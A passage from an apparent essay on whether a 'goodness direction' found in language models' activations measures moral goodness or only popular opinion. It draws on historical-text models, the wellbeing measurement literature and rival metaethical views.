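0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)

The next table starts from the probabilities after the earlier pass.

| Probability that the researcher is right (*q*) | Goodness after a pass | What people call good after a pass |
|---|---|---|
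| 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

The conclusion a reader should draw from this result therefore depends on whether they accept the researcher's moral verdicts. A reader who is sure the verdicts are right should now think the direction probably tracks goodness, but one who is sure the verdicts are wrong has learned nothing about whether it tracks goodness or opinion. Even a reader who accepts the verdicts now has to consider that the direction might instead track the opinions of a minority in the training text who agree with the researcher.

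Past moral mistakes are natural test cases because nearly all readers now agree about them, but they cannot separate the two interpretations in a model trained on modern text. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that most people once accepted slavery and the exclusion of women from voting, and condemned homosexuality and having children outside marriage. Modern text includes today's judgments of these views, so both interpretations predict the same scores.

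Models trained only on old text would avoid this problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several whose training text ends at dates from 1875 to 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Talkie's developers also released a second model with the same architecture and training budget, trained on contemporary web text.

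A researcher could build a goodness direction in each twin from acts that people judged the same way in both periods, such as rescues and robberies. The researcher could then project onto it descriptions of acts on which opinion has changed, such as two men living together as a couple. The older model's direction should give the couple a low score if it tracks the opinion of its period, but not if it tracks goodness and modern opinion is right about the couple.

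The outputs of models trained only on historical text suggest that they absorb the opinions of their time. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave the smallest model the opening phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", it continued with the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The paper cautions that the prompt named the topic, so the sample shows only that such text can be elicited. A model imitating an old newspaper might also write this way regardless of how it internally evaluates the content.

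Even if the older model's direction departed from the majority opinion of its period, that wouldn't establish that it tracks goodness, because reformers were writing too and the model could have learned their views. Yakura and colleagues add that surviving text over-represents literate and well-connected people, so a historical model is not a reliable sample of what people in 1930 believed. The researcher also has to assume that the modern verdict is right, which is a moral judgment, though one that many readers share.

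The same problem is easier for facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a probe that separates an era's mistaken beliefs from statements classed as false for that era. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to that of a truth probe, which suggests that a model can represent what people believed separately from what is true. However, the experimenters already knew which beliefs were mistaken. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the main difficulty in extracting a model's hidden knowledge as finding patterns that still hold on questions where people can't check the answers. For facts, researchers can test whether patterns hold by withholding answers that experts know, but ethics has no experts whose answers everyone accepts on the disputed cases.

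Other tests replace verdicts on particular cases with a more general assumption. One is to see whether a direction predicts where opinion will move:

later opinion = *a* + *b* × present opinion + *c* × score + error

If *c* is clearly above zero, the score contains information that present opinion lacks. With a model from 1913, a researcher could run this test now, using today's opinion as the later opinion. But the result supports the goodness reading only if opinion tends to move toward the truth, which is a moral judgment about a century of history. A model might also predict the change from signs in the text that a reform movement was growing.

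A consistency test needs a weaker assumption, that redescribing an outcome doesn't change how good it is, which is presumably true. People choosing between two medical programs often change their preference when the results are described as lives lost instead of lives saved, even though the outcomes are the same. A direction that gave both descriptions of a program the same score would be more consistent than popular opinion, and testing this doesn't require deciding which program is better. But passing is weak evidence that the direction measures goodness, because a cruel standard can also be consistent, and so can a version of popular opinion with the inconsistencies removed.

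All these tests use a moral assumption somewhere. A weak assumption is easier to accept, but it also rules out fewer rivals.

### The precedent of wellbeing

The closest precedent is how social scientists measure wellbeing, mostly with questionnaires. People value both wellbeing and goodness, and theorists disagree about what each one is. Candidates for wellbeing include pleasure, satisfaction with one's life, and flourishing (functioning well and developing one's abilities).

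In construct validation, researchers start with a rough theory and a crude questionnaire and use each to correct the other. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, think this method is sound in principle but find that, in practice, psychologists avoid theory and rely too heavily on statistics.

Two quite different measures can both pass the tests. For example, questionnaires that ask people to evaluate their lives correlate more strongly with material prosperity, while questionnaires about feelings correlate more strongly with things like being treated with respect, having friends to count on and learning something new. Both patterns look plausible for a measure of wellbeing. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because those scores respond more to income and good government, but if wellbeing consists of pleasure, it may not depend much on either. We can't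 tell from the correlations which measure is better without a view about what wellbeing is.

Another result is that statistics can determine what a measure contains. PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, was made by using factor analysis to shorten a long list of English mood words. It includes "attentive" and "alert" but leaves out joy, sadness and tranquility, which seem much more important to wellbeing. BERT's moral direction has a similar fault, since it was also chosen statistically and its top verbs describe friendliness more than virtue.

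Alexandrova and Haybron propose that a measure must also have *normative validity*, meaning that it reflects what is important about the construct. To show this for a goodness direction, researchers would have to explain why the features that raise or lower the score matter morally. The requirement is reasonable, but philosophers will disagree about whether a given direction meets it.

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova (2018) calls "long commutes lower wellbeing" a *mixed claim*, a causal or statistical hypothesis in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. "This score rises with the goodness of the act" is also a mixed claim.

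The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to keep value judgments out of science, and one way to do that is to make mixed claims conditional. For example, a researcher can say "if wellbeing is life satisfaction, long commutes lower it" without accepting any theory of wellbeing. Similarly, if a direction passes tests based on a utilitarian's list of predictions, a researcher can conclude that, assuming utilitarianism is true, the direction measures goodness well.

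Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which conditional claims to test. There are too many theories of wellbeing, including the theory that it is knowledge of God, to test them all, and choosing among them requires a value judgment. Talking only about "what our community calls wellbeing" doesn't avoid this, because members of a community disagree and any way of resolving their disagreement is a value judgment. The objection also applies to a direction for what people call good, because researchers have to decide whose ratings count and whether to average the ratings of people who flatly disagree.

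Alexandrova therefore accepts mixed claims and proposes rules for handling them:

1. State the value judgments behind a measure.
2. Check whether a finding holds under rival value judgments.
3. If it doesn't, hold a public deliberation that includes experts, the researchers, the officials who will use the measure and the people it will affect.

Between 2010 and 2012, the UK's Office for National Statistics did something similar when it consulted the public about how to measure national wellbeing.

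A goodness direction could satisfy the second rule by fitting the lists of a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist. But those lists agree mainly on easy cases, where popular opinion usually agrees too. In the other cases, deliberation would give people a reason to accept the values behind a direction, but it wouldn't establish that those values are correct. Alexandrova doesn't claim that it would, and says we can consult people without assuming that wellbeing is whatever they say it is.

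*Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (Lange and Grünbaum, 2023) argues that construct validation does not answer some skeptics. In its example, one questionnaire for students measures self-discovery, on the theory that wellbeing means developing one's abilities, and another measures the balance of pleasant and unpleasant mental states. If the second questionnaire has the more plausible correlations with life satisfaction, income and social life, then by the logic of construct validation, this is evidence that students' wellbeing consists of pleasant states.

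Many moral philosophers would reject that inference because they are *methodological non-naturalists*, who think that only reflection on arguments and examples can settle what wellbeing is. Lange and Grünbaum argue that validation increases confidence in a measure only because the data could have led researchers to revise the theory behind it and didn't. Someone who denies that data can ever revise such a theory therefore has no reason to trust the measure more when it passes.

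A defender of validation could reply that measurement in physics improved because scientists let theories and instruments correct each other. The skeptic can answer that this worked for temperature because temperature is not evaluative. Lange and Grünbaum conclude that the defender's reply assumes what the skeptic denies. In their view, if data can revise theories of wellbeing, many philosophers will think the theories no longer capture what is valuable, but if data can't revise them, construct validation can't answer doubts about the measures.

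The argument seems right, and the problem is probably worse for goodness. Suppose that a direction passed every other test but gave the same scores to kept promises and broken ones. Most people would blame the direction rather than conclude that promises don't matter, so the test would not really put the theory behind it at risk. Validation is still useful to a methodological non-naturalist, who can arrive at a moral theory by reflection and then test whether a direction follows it. Lange and Grünbaum allow validation the same limited role for wellbeing.

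Sun and Schwitzgebel raise a further difficulty with putting goodness on a single scale. Measuring how good a person is overall requires some correct way to weigh one moral consideration against another, and there may be no exact answer to whether it is worse to kill a dog or to fail to prevent the deaths of two dogs. They think rough comparisons are still possible, since Stalin was clearly worse than Martin Luther King Jr. Projecting activations onto a direction hides this problem because it always produces a number. If Sun and Schwitzgebel are right, a small difference between two scores might not correspond to any real moral difference, even if a large one could.

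### What a full pass would mean on different metaethical views

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Philosophers with different metaethical views could agree that a direction is a stable variable in the model and that it matches the human concept of goodness. They would still disagree about whether passing every test also supports the claim that the direction tracks goodness itself.

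A *naturalist realist* believes that goodness is a natural property, such as a tendency to promote wellbeing. A naturalist can therefore treat a goodness direction as a rough instrument, like an early thermometer, that further research may improve. A naturalist with a definite theory also has a criterion. If good acts are those that promote wellbeing, researchers could measure how much each of 50 charity programs improves people's lives and ask the public to estimate the same effects. If the direction's scores matched the measured effects where the public was wrong, that would support the view that the direction measures goodness rather than popular opinion, provided the results weren't in the model's training data. Anyone who rejects the theory could dismiss the test. Some naturalists would also object to using data to choose the theory, because they believe that only reflection can reveal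 which natural property goodness is.

A *non-naturalist realist* believes that there are moral facts, but not of the kind that science studies. Many non-naturalists also think that goodness causes nothing. If they are right, no direction can be a valid measure of goodness on the causal account of Borsboom and colleagues. Passing all the tests could still indirectly support the claim that a direction tracks goodness. If careful reflection gives people some knowledge of what is good, their writing will contain some of that knowledge, and a model could learn it. The strength of that support then depends on how reliable moral reflection is.

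The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes an evolutionary argument against that reliability. The argument is that human morals are fundamentally adaptations for survival and reproduction and have nothing to do with moral truth. If that is right, moral opinion contains no information about goodness, and neither does a model trained on it. The prior of 0.2 in the example should then be close to zero. Naturalists face this argument too, but some have an easier reply. If goodness consists in promoting wellbeing, for instance, natural selection could plausibly have made people notice many things that affect it.

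*Constructivists* believe that moral truths are the results of a suitable procedure, such as an agreement that people would reach if they were informed, consistent and impartial. They would count opinion after good deliberation as relevant evidence, but wouldn't consider a match with present opinion enough. Alexandrova's proposal draws on deliberative polls, which measure people's attitudes before and after they discuss a question with experts available. A researcher could check whether a direction's scores are closer to people's attitudes after the discussion than before it. If so, that would be evidence that the direction measures goodness rather than present opinion, but only to the extent that the poll resembles the ideal procedure. Constructivists disagree about what the ideal procedure is, and choosing one may itself require moral judgment.

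An *expressivist* believes that moral statements mainly express attitudes, such as approval or disapproval, rather than describe facts. On this view, someone who says "the direction tracks goodness" is partly endorsing the pattern of scores, not hypothesizing about how the scores relate to a further fact. Test results can give an expressivist reasons for that endorsement by showing, for example, that the scores respond to consent and not to grammar, but no result can compel it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) mentions a version called quasi-realism, on which moral statements can be true in a minimal sense. A quasi-realist can therefore sincerely say that a direction really tracks goodness, while treating this as a moral statement. Expressivists have a particular reason to care about steering experiments, because a variable that never affected a model's choices would have little in common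 with approval.

An *error theorist* believes that moral statements try to describe objective moral facts, but that there are no such facts. An error theorist therefore gives the goodness reading a prior of zero, and no test result can raise it. If popular opinion and valence each start at 0.5 in the earlier example, a pass leaves them at 0.82 and 0.18. The direction could still match the human concept of goodness perfectly, just as a direction could match the concept of a witch in a model that had read enough about witches. Lu notes that error theorists can still assess moral practices by their social effects, such as whether they promote cooperation. A direction that predicts what people will condemn could help them do that.
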